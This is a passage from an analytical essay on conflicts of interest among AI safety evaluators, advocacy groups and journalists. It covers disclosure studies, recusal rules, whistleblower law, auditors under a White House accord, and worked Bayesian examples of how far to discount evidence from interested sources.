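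Other experiments show that the effect of disclosure depends on the setting. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure led to less biased advice when recipients could punish the adviser. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one, so that they could declare that they had none. A donation policy might work the same way if an evaluator turns down a gift because it would look bad on the funders page.

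Readers may also ignore a disclosure. In a trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with nearly 1,500 manuscripts, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) gave some peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withheld them from others. The statements made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings of the papers' quality. Perhaps the reviewers judged the methods and found nothing wrong, but unlike most readers of an AI safety report, they were experts whose job was to look for problems.

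Unlike the adviser in the coin experiment, an evaluator publishes under its own name, usually shows its methods and wants people to believe its next report. These are good reasons to expect less exaggeration, but they are weaker when a company has redacted the evidence, because nobody outside can then catch an exaggeration.

Specific disclosures are more useful than general ones. A reader can judge the size of a conflict from "Anthropic employees supplied 32% of our revenue" but not from "we receive support from a range of donors". METR names many of its supporters but does not give amounts in its general list, while Epoch gives both dates and amounts.

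The disclosure also has to reach the person reading the article. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, its reporters disclose the relationship when they write about a funder. But Coefficient also helps fund Tarbell, Transformer's publisher, which places early-career journalists in other newsrooms. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that *Time* has had four of these journalists on its staff. *Time* would need to print its own disclosure, because its readers may not see the one on Transformer's website.

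### Keeping conflicted staff off an assessment

An organisation can assign staff with a conflict of interest to other work. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Transluce likewise excludes anyone who works for the company or has a significant financial interest in it, including one held through a spouse or dependant. Transformer doesn't let reporters directly cover a company that employs their spouse. It also bans staff from owning individual shares in companies it covers.

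These rules cover money, jobs and marriage. Transformer explicitly does not disclose friendships. Reporters would find it hard to list them all, but friendship is one of the ties that people in this small field worry about most.

It can also be hard to write a rule that covers marriage. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, so a rule about board members' spouses would not have applied at the time. Transluce's minimum rule might not cover even a serving board member's spouse, because a seat on a nonprofit board is not necessarily a financial interest. Transluce could still act under its broader policy,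 which lets it respond to other conflicts by recusing people or giving their work extra scrutiny.

METR's conflict policy contains a more flexible test. Staff are supposed to write down the full details of any conflict, imagine publishing them, and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies this test to the whole field and thinks the field fails it. He mapped the ties between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Billionaires invest in the companies and fund the charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

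METR wrote its test for the staff on a particular assessment, and Bak-Coleman extends it to funders and an entire network. That seems fair as a question about public trust, his main concern. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular report is biased, because the map shows who is connected to whom but not what anyone changed as a result. Recusal cannot solve the problem he describes, because if everyone at an evaluator shares the same donors and former colleagues, nobody without a conflict can take over.

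### A written right to disagree in public

None of these measures helps a researcher who thinks her own director is making a mistake. She needs her employer to promise that she can publish her view under her own name and keep her job. Transformer encourages its staff to share their own views, and Epoch says its staff have diverse opinions about AI policy while the organisation takes no position. Both are good signs, but encouragement is weaker than a right because a manager can withdraw it as soon as someone acts on it.

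Anthropic agreed in advance that Joe Carlsmith could publish criticism of the AI industry without approval, and a nonprofit could promise every employee something similar. To be worth much, the promise would have to cover criticism of the organisation's leaders by name and require staff to give notice rather than seek approval. The director might get 48 hours to point out confidential information or factual errors, and the author would make the final decision about everything else. If they disagreed about what was confidential, a board member could decide.

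An advocacy organisation can reasonably object that it needs a consistent public position. It could exclude its few official spokespeople from the protection, or require them not to give personal views on their own subject during a campaign. It has much less reason to restrict its researchers, or to stop a lobbyist from saying that the director treats staff badly.

Even a well-drafted right to speak does not prevent informal penalties. A director can honour it and keep a critic on full pay, but stop inviting her to meetings or give her a lukewarm reference two years later. A board could reduce the risk of a lukewarm reference by agreeing that someone other than the criticised director will write it.

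### Whom the law protects

Most American employees work "at will", so a private employer can dismiss them for any reason that a statute or contract does not forbid. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, so it does not protect staff from a private nonprofit. An employee who criticises her director therefore needs a specific law to protect her. Most whistleblowing laws deal with crimes, breaches of regulations or dangers to the public, which usually excludes complaints about a bad research strategy.

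| Law | Main people protected | Covers criticism of a nonprofit director's lawful strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Certain safety staff at frontier AI developers | No |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Workers who report breaches of the Act | No |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors who report AI dangers or violations | Very unlikely |
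| US National Labor Relations Act | Non-supervisory employees acting together | Only if it concerns working conditions |
| UK whistleblowing law | Workers who report listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger | Rarely |

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The law forbids contracts that prevent such reports and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

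The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not social media posts. It also does not cover METR's staff, even those who work in Anthropic's office, because Anthropic does not employ them. An older California law protects employees more widely, including nonprofit staff, when they tell the authorities or their managers about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. A researcher can rely on that law to report that her director has misused a grant, but not to complain that the director has spent it legally on useless research.

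Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The Directive protects contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, so it could help an evaluator's employee who reports a company's breach that she learned of through her work. People who go public are normally protected only if they first reported to the authorities and received no adequate response, or if the danger is imminent. The Directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without literally breaking it, but does not cover a nonprofit's plan that is merely unwise.

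The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than SB 53 in some respects. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and it would cover failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI even if those failures broke no law. It would also stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights. A nonprofit employee who argued that her director's strategy was such a danger would probably fail unless the nonprofit was building or using something hazardous.

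American labour law is more relevant to ordinary workplace disputes. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer broke the law merely by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. A federal appeals court upheld the result the following year without endorsing all of the Board's reasoning. In 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on enforcing the ruling. Presidents appoint the Board's members, and later Boards often reverse earlier ones, so the ruling may not last.

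This law would be most useful to people with complaints like those about Nate Soares's behaviour at MIRI. Two employees who jointly objected to a director's outbursts would be complaining about working conditions, but they would have a much weaker claim if they argued that MIRI should do different research. The Act also excludes independent contractors and supervisors, and in a nonprofit of ten people, supervisors may include anyone senior enough to know what the director is doing.

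Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a British worker can make a protected disclosure if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show, among other things, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to somebody's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal, and a contract cannot remove this right. An employee of a British charity might qualify if she thought its experiments could endanger people, but would not if she only thought it should spend less on lobbying. The Charity Commission is one of the bodies she could approach about the danger.

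She would still be better protected than most American employees, because British employers need a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss staff who have served a qualifying period. That period has been two years and is due to fall to six months in January 2027. However, a tribunal could find the dismissal fair if it decided that her public attacks had destroyed the working relationship.

### Auditors under the White House accord

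The companies are about to hire more outside reviewers. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines, under which each is to set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, and hire an "external auditor" for the same purpose, by the end of the year (White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

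An external auditor may not be independent. A consulting firm that earns millions from a company's other contracts is external, and so is an evaluator that gets a third of its income from the company's staff. In the published deadlines, the White House called the board committee that each company will aim to convene by 31 January 2027 "independent", but called the auditor only "external".

Companies pay their financial auditors too, but American law adds protections for companies listed on a stock exchange. A committee of the board appoints the auditor, the auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting, the lead partner must change every five years, and a regulator inspects the auditor's work. The dated commitments for AI auditors include nothing comparable. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi in September, before the accord, that the companies' voluntary transparency depended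 on their goodwill, which was not sufficient.

Some companies and evaluators set their own rules. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits most likely to do the reviews. The rule's effect depends mainly on whether such donations count as a financial interest. If they do, Transluce may be ineligible to review Anthropic; otherwise, a reviewer that owns no shares in the company could still depend on donations from its shareholders.

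The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Under this rule, Transluce can accept gifts from employees and METR can refuse them, so a buyer who wants an auditor that doesn't accept such gifts has to read each auditor's policy.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments, and that the Frontier Model Forum help start the fund. If the fund's managers chose the evaluators, Anthropic could no longer refuse to pay an evaluator that criticised it. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, so the managers would need to be independent of it. The evaluators would still need each company to give them access to its models and data.

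## How much to discount an assessment from an interested source

People accused of holding an opinion for money often reply that the accusation is a fallacy, because an argument is equally good whoever makes it. The economist Bryan Caplan complains in *The Fantasyland of Conflict of Interest* that when his writing reaches a mass audience, the typical commenter ignores his arguments and replies, "You're funded by the Koch brothers!" (the Kochs are known for supporting libertarian causes). He takes the comment to imply that nobody could sincerely hold his views, and that he would readily say something else for a different price.

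An economist's donors may not have shaped his views. If they support him because he was already a libertarian, their money affects how many people hear him, not what he thinks. But readers can disregard his funding only when they can check his argument. A reader can redo a calculation based on public figures, whoever his donors are. If he tells her instead that he has read 40 studies and found them convincing, she is relying on his judgement, so it matters who pays him.

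The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. She has direct justification for a conclusion when she can see for herself that the premises are true and support it, but often only a specialist could check them. She may still have indirect justification if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, which suggests that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression. The speaker's interests therefore matter far more to someone who has only the speaker's word than to someone who has checked the premises.

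*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article with seventeen authors, argued that AI risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that strongly commit them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI companies. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the affiliations.

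Casper and his co-authors say that a policymaker might have read the article very differently had she known its five authors' affiliations. She can judge the general principle for herself, whoever proposes it. The affiliations would matter much more if one of the five then told her that today's evidence falls short of the standard, because she probably couldn't check that claim.

### True statements that someone has selected

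An argument made entirely of true statements can still mislead if the speaker chose which ones to include. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" whom the owner of a box has hired to persuade buyers that it contains a diamond. The arguer may not lie, but he can leave out facts. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. Both statements are true, but a buyer who became a little more confident about the diamond after every such fact would end up believing whatever the owner had hired the arguer to claim.

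Yudkowsky makes the problem exact with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. What a listener should conclude depends on how the speaker decided what to report:

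| The speaker's rule | Odds that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | 8 to 1 in favour |
| Report every head and no tails | 16 to 1 against |
| Report those flips only if all ten make a heads-biased coin more than 98% likely | At least 64 to 1 in favour |

If the rule is to report only heads, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds are 8 to 128, or 1 to 16. Yudkowsky does not work out the odds for the 98% rule. But ten flips can only give odds of 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on to 1, and 64 to 1 is the lowest of these that gives a probability above 98%.

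An advocacy organisation that circulates every alarming AI incident and no reassuring ones is like someone who reports only the coin flips that land heads. Three frightening test results mean little until the reader knows how many tests there were. The economist Robin Hanson commented under Yudkowsky's essay that the practical question is which filters doctors, lawyers, teachers and others typically apply. An AI safety organisation's contracts, hiring and funding help show which filters it applies.

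Yudkowsky also warns against using this idea to dismiss any unwelcome argument. Someone who already follows a debate probably knows the best points on her own side. If an opponent shows her a new fact, she has no reason to assume that there is an equally good fact on her side that she hasn't heard, so she should give the new one weight. She should be more careful when the subject is new to her and she has heard only one side.

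In an earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky argued that a hired arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which side paid more. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so a convincing case is at least weak evidence that the claim is true. That seems right, and it implies that a poor case from a well-funded arguer is evidence against his claim. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in the comments that a listener's confidence should rise with each point the arguer makes and drop sharply when he stops, because she then knows that he has nothing to add.

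### What silence shows

A likelihood ratio measures how much more likely a speaker is to make a statement if it is true than if it is false. A reader multiplies her prior odds by this ratio. If she starts at even odds and hears a statement with a ratio of 3, she ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. A statement that the speaker would be equally likely to make either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change her odds. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. If 95% of company-sponsored studies avoid an unfavourable conclusion, a doctor learns very little about a drug from another study that does the same.

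Staff silence is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a nonprofit has a serious problem, such as a director who misleads donors. If the problem is real, there is a 60% chance that staff who are free to speak would criticise the nonprofit publicly, and a 10% chance that constrained staff would. If there is no problem, there is a 2% chance that either group would wrongly criticise it.

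If the staff are free and say nothing, the calculation is as follows:

- Silence if there is a problem: 100% − 60% = 40%
- Silence if there is none: 100% − 2% = 98%
- Chance of a problem after silence: 40 ÷ (40 + 98) = about 29%

For constrained staff, the 40 becomes 90, and 90 ÷ (90 + 98) is about 48%, so their silence barely changes the reader's initial estimate.

| | Free staff | Constrained staff |
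|---|---|---|
| Chance of a problem after silence | 29% | 48% |
| Chance of a problem after criticism | 97% | 83% |

Readers often don't know whether staff are free to speak or constrained. If a reader thinks the two are equally likely, silence should lower her estimate from 50% to about 40%. She would learn more by finding out whether the staff are free to speak than by waiting for more silence. Silence from constrained staff is poor evidence of either guilt or innocence, because staff with nothing to report are silent too.

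### When criticism costs the critic something

In the example above, criticism from constrained staff was weaker evidence (a likelihood ratio of 10% ÷ 2% = 5) than criticism from free staff (60% ÷ 2% = 30). Yet people tend to believe a researcher who loses her job for criticising her employer, because she has made a statement against interest, a claim that loses its speaker money, position or friends.

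The reason is that the constraint deterred staff with a real problem to report, but did not deter those who were wrong. Risk makes criticism more credible only if it deters baseless critics more than well-founded ones. Here it cut well-founded criticism to a sixth, from 60% to 10%, so it would have to cut baseless criticism by more than that to make the critics who remain more believable:

- If baseless criticism stays at 2%, the ratio is 5.
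- If it also falls to a sixth, or 0.33%, the ratio is 30, the same as for free staff.
- If it falls to 0.1%, the ratio is 100.

A large personal sacrifice is better evidence that an accuser is sincere than that she is right. Someone who invents a story about her director risks exposure and perhaps a lawsuit, and has no troubled conscience to make the risk worthwhile. But someone who is sincerely mistaken expects to be proved right, and may give up as much as someone who is right. Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose most of his family's wealth shows that he distrusted OpenAI's leaders, but it is much weaker evidence that they deserved his distrust.

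The cost may also be smaller than it looks, because a critic can gain from speaking out in other ways:

- attention, as with Jacob Coxon's resignation thread
- a job, a grant or a book contract from people who dislike the organisation she criticised
- approval from a new group of friends
- harm to a rival in which she owns shares
- revenge for bad treatment
- a clear conscience

A former employee who moves straight to a campaign group that opposes her old company may have gained more than she lost. If so, her criticism of the company is not against her interest. It can still be correct, but the reader should judge it like any other claim from that campaign group.

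Organisations can also make statements against their own interest. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's August report had moderately improved his view of the company. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic disclosed, but had not expected it to disclose them all. His judgement was conditional on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it". This condition is important because a company could admit several small mistakes to look candid while hiding a large one. METR read the private version of the report, so it is better placed than Mowshowitz to judge whether Anthropic met the condition.

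### Several endorsements from one source

Suppose a reader thinks a company's safety plan is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Three organisations then endorse it, and each endorsement is three times as likely if the plan is sound than if it is unsound. If the three judged the plan independently, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises her estimate that the plan is sound from 50% to 96%. If two of them just repeated the third, the ratio is still 3, and her estimate should rise only to 75%.

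Goldman compares people who merely repeat an opinion to a guru's followers, who add no evidence for his opinion however many of them there are. He also proves that a follower's agreement can add nothing even if she sometimes disagrees with the guru. If she repeats 80% of what he says, and is just as likely to repeat his errors as his truths, her endorsement adds nothing to his. Goldman calls her a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, she must be more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong. She could do this by running her own experiment or by checking his reasons for flaws he missed.

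Most real endorsements fall between copying and independence. Suppose the second and third organisations each read the earlier assessments critically, and would agree 90% of the time if the plan was sound and 60% of the time if it was not. Each endorsement then multiplies the ratio by 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. The combined ratio is 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75, which raises the probability that the plan is sound to 87%.

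Organisations with the same funder can still reach their conclusions independently. If three Coefficient grantees tested the plan separately and each would have published a bad result, their agreement is nearly as strong as evidence as agreement between unconnected organisations. The shared funding matters if it affects what they would publish. It also matters if the funder chose them because they already supported the plan, since it could probably have found three supporters of an unsound plan too. In that case, a reader can still learn from their reasons, but not from their agreement. A reader could also look for cases where the same funder's grantees rejected a similar plan.

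The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat expert opinions as independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field often learn from the same third person even if they never influence each other. In AI safety, where many researchers read the same forums and share donors, Goldman's view is the better default. He also worried about biases that affect an entire field. A research community that competes for money may get used to overstating its evidence to outsiders, in which case a second opinion from inside the community won't correct the first.

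### How much readers discount in practice

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a conflict of interest lowers people's trust in research. Participants read short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned about a possible conflict and said how it changed their trust. The researchers varied the details of the conflict at random. The sample included leading economists (18% response rate), other academic economists (8%), and 1,500 members of the American public.

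On average, learning of a conflict reduced trust by 28%, but the details mattered a great deal:

| What participants learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before release | −52% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The data belonged to a company, and the finding favoured its industry | −27% |
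| The data belonged to a company, and the finding went against its industry | −13% |
| The company that supplied the data gave up its right to review the paper | +12% |

A fee 100 times larger had only a small effect on how much participants discounted the findings, while control over the data had a very large effect. Participants discounted findings against the data owner's interest about half as much as findings in its favour.

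The 28% understates the effect, because participants already suspected that some of the papers had conflicts before they learned of one. Barrios and colleagues estimated from published papers that about 39% do, and corrected for it:

- Discount = 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.39 × 0.72) = 0.39

They conclude that a paper with a conflict is worth 39% less than the same paper without one (the two 39% figures match by coincidence). The discount is larger than it sounds because it applies to the reader's final belief, not to the change in it. If a reader starts at 50% and an unconflicted paper would take her to 94%, a 39% discount leaves her at 57%, so the conflicted paper moves her by 7 percentage points instead of 44.

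The respondents were reacting to imaginary papers, and the researchers had to put numbers on their answers, counting "somewhat" less trust as 20% less, for example. The survey also doesn't show how much readers should discount. To check whether the discount was reasonable, Barrios and colleagues took the gap that Fabo and colleagues had found between central bankers' and academics' studies of quantitative easing, and calculated that a rational reader should cut trust by 16% in response. In the closest survey question, about a scholar who had been an expert witness for the US government, trust fell by 14.5%.

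That match is less impressive than it looks. The 14.5% is an average of 8%, when the survey left out the witness's pay, and 21%, when it included the $400,000 she had received. The 16% also depends on counting the whole gap between central bankers and academics as bias. If selection explains part of the gap, a rational reader should discount the bankers' findings less.

Evidence from medicine suggests that no single discount can be right. Barrios and colleagues pooled 53 papers on industry funding. In randomised trials, the odds of a favourable result were 1.26 times as high when a manufacturer was involved. In observational studies, where researchers have far more choices to make, they were 22.4 times as high. If half of independent studies are favourable, then 56% of trials and 96% of observational studies with a manufacturer involved would be favourable. Under the formula used for the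 central bank figures, these rates justify a discount of about 6% for a trial and 31% for an observational study. A 39% discount on both would be much too large for the trial.

People may also discount less in practice than they say they do. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between conflicted and unconflicted papers in two economics journals. In medicine, *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that experts were less likely to recommend an article to family doctors if it disclosed a conflict. Barrios and colleagues put the drop at only 7% to 16.5%, though they suspect some experts were afraid to offend powerful authors.

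Specialists seem too easy on their colleagues. When the survey described a merger study by a highly paid expert witness for a company, merger specialists cut their trust by 23%, while financial economists cut theirs by 39%. When it described a financial study by an author with a $1 million consulting fee, financial economists cut their trust by only 15%, and merger specialists by 36%. Neither group had been more sceptical of its own field beforehand, so they had not already allowed for the conflicts. AI safety researchers probably make the same mistake when they read one another's reports, so they should discount their friends' work more than feels natural.

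### An advocacy group's estimate of catastrophe

Suppose an advocacy organisation publishes an estimate that AI has a 40% chance of causing human extinction. The number is probably too high, because the group attracts worried staff and donors, and a low estimate would make its work seem less urgent. Some staff may lower their estimates to sound reasonable, but the pressure to do so is likely to be weaker in a group that campaigns on the danger.

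How much to discount the group's 40% figure depends on how likely the group would have been to publish it if the real risk were 2%, so it would be wrong to take 39% off it. If the group would have published it anyway, the figure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should not change her estimate because of it. The group's arguments could still persuade her, and she can check some of them.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best guide for a layperson. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see who was right. No one will ever be able to usefully check a forecast of extinction. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that estimating the probability of such risks "is not meaningful" because there is no past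 data to calibrate the estimates. This is an equally strong objection to anyone who treats the 40% as a measurement and to a company executive who puts the risk at 1%.

The most useful evidence would be the same people's record on nearer forecasts, such as dated predictions of what AI would be able to do by 2026. The reader should take the 40% more seriously if that record is good, and less seriously if they repeatedly exaggerated. Even a good record would not settle the matter, because someone can predict AI's abilities well and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of it.

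### An employee's praise for the leaders' strategy

If an employee of a small nonprofit posts that its leaders have an excellent strategy, her bias is probably towards praise, because the director decides her pay and will write her next reference. The survey suggests that readers take career hopes about as seriously as money. When a study found that chief executives were underpaid and its author was looking for a seat on a company board, participants cut their trust in the study by 42%, nearly as much as for the $1 million fee.

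Suppose an employee posts praise for her director's strategy, which a reader had thought 50% likely to be good. She would praise a good strategy with a probability of 50%. If she depends on the director's goodwill, she might praise a bad one with a probability of 30%. Her praise is then about 1.7 times as likely if the strategy is good, which raises the reader's estimate to about 63%. If she is free to say what she thinks, she might praise a bad strategy with a probability of only 5%, and the same post raises the estimate to about 91%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the reader needs to know what the employee would have written if she thought the strategy was bad.

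When an employee praises her nonprofit's strategy, the best evidence that she could have criticised it safely would be a colleague at her level who had publicly criticised the same leaders and was still doing well there. A famous researcher who kept his job after such criticism would be weaker evidence, because the nonprofit might be unwilling to lose him. It also helps to know whether the employee admired the strategy before she applied.

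### An evaluator's criticism of a company

METR criticised Anthropic for saying in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, when an unpublished figure implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, so it is more likely to have softened the criticism than exaggerated it. It also has a weaker incentive to exaggerate, since alarming findings may attract work and donations.

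Readers can see for themselves that "not yet by a factor of 2" gives a misleading impression of 1.97, but they have to trust METR that 1.97 is the right figure, because it comes from documents that Anthropic has not published. The same is true of much of the evidence for METR's own estimate of the acceleration. But METR also published a result that weakens its estimate, which a source arguing only for its own conclusion would have left out. According to Bot Mutiny, the benchmark index suggested a speed-up of only 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic's alone. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

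The survey found that trust fell by 52% when a data owner had the right to review a paper. That figure does not apply directly to METR's review of the August report, because Anthropic could remove non-public information but METR controlled the conclusions. Anthropic also had more reason to remove unfavourable than favourable evidence, so its right to redact should make readers more suspicious of METR's favourable findings than of its criticisms. Readers should therefore discount the conclusion that catastrophic risk was low more than the warning that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

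A second evaluator with different donors and no former METR staff could read the unredacted evidence, and its results could change how much weight all these findings deserve. If it reached about the same figures, readers would no longer have to rely on METR's judgement alone. Anthropic's public statement would look much more reasonable if the evaluator found that the research had sped up by only 1.3 times.
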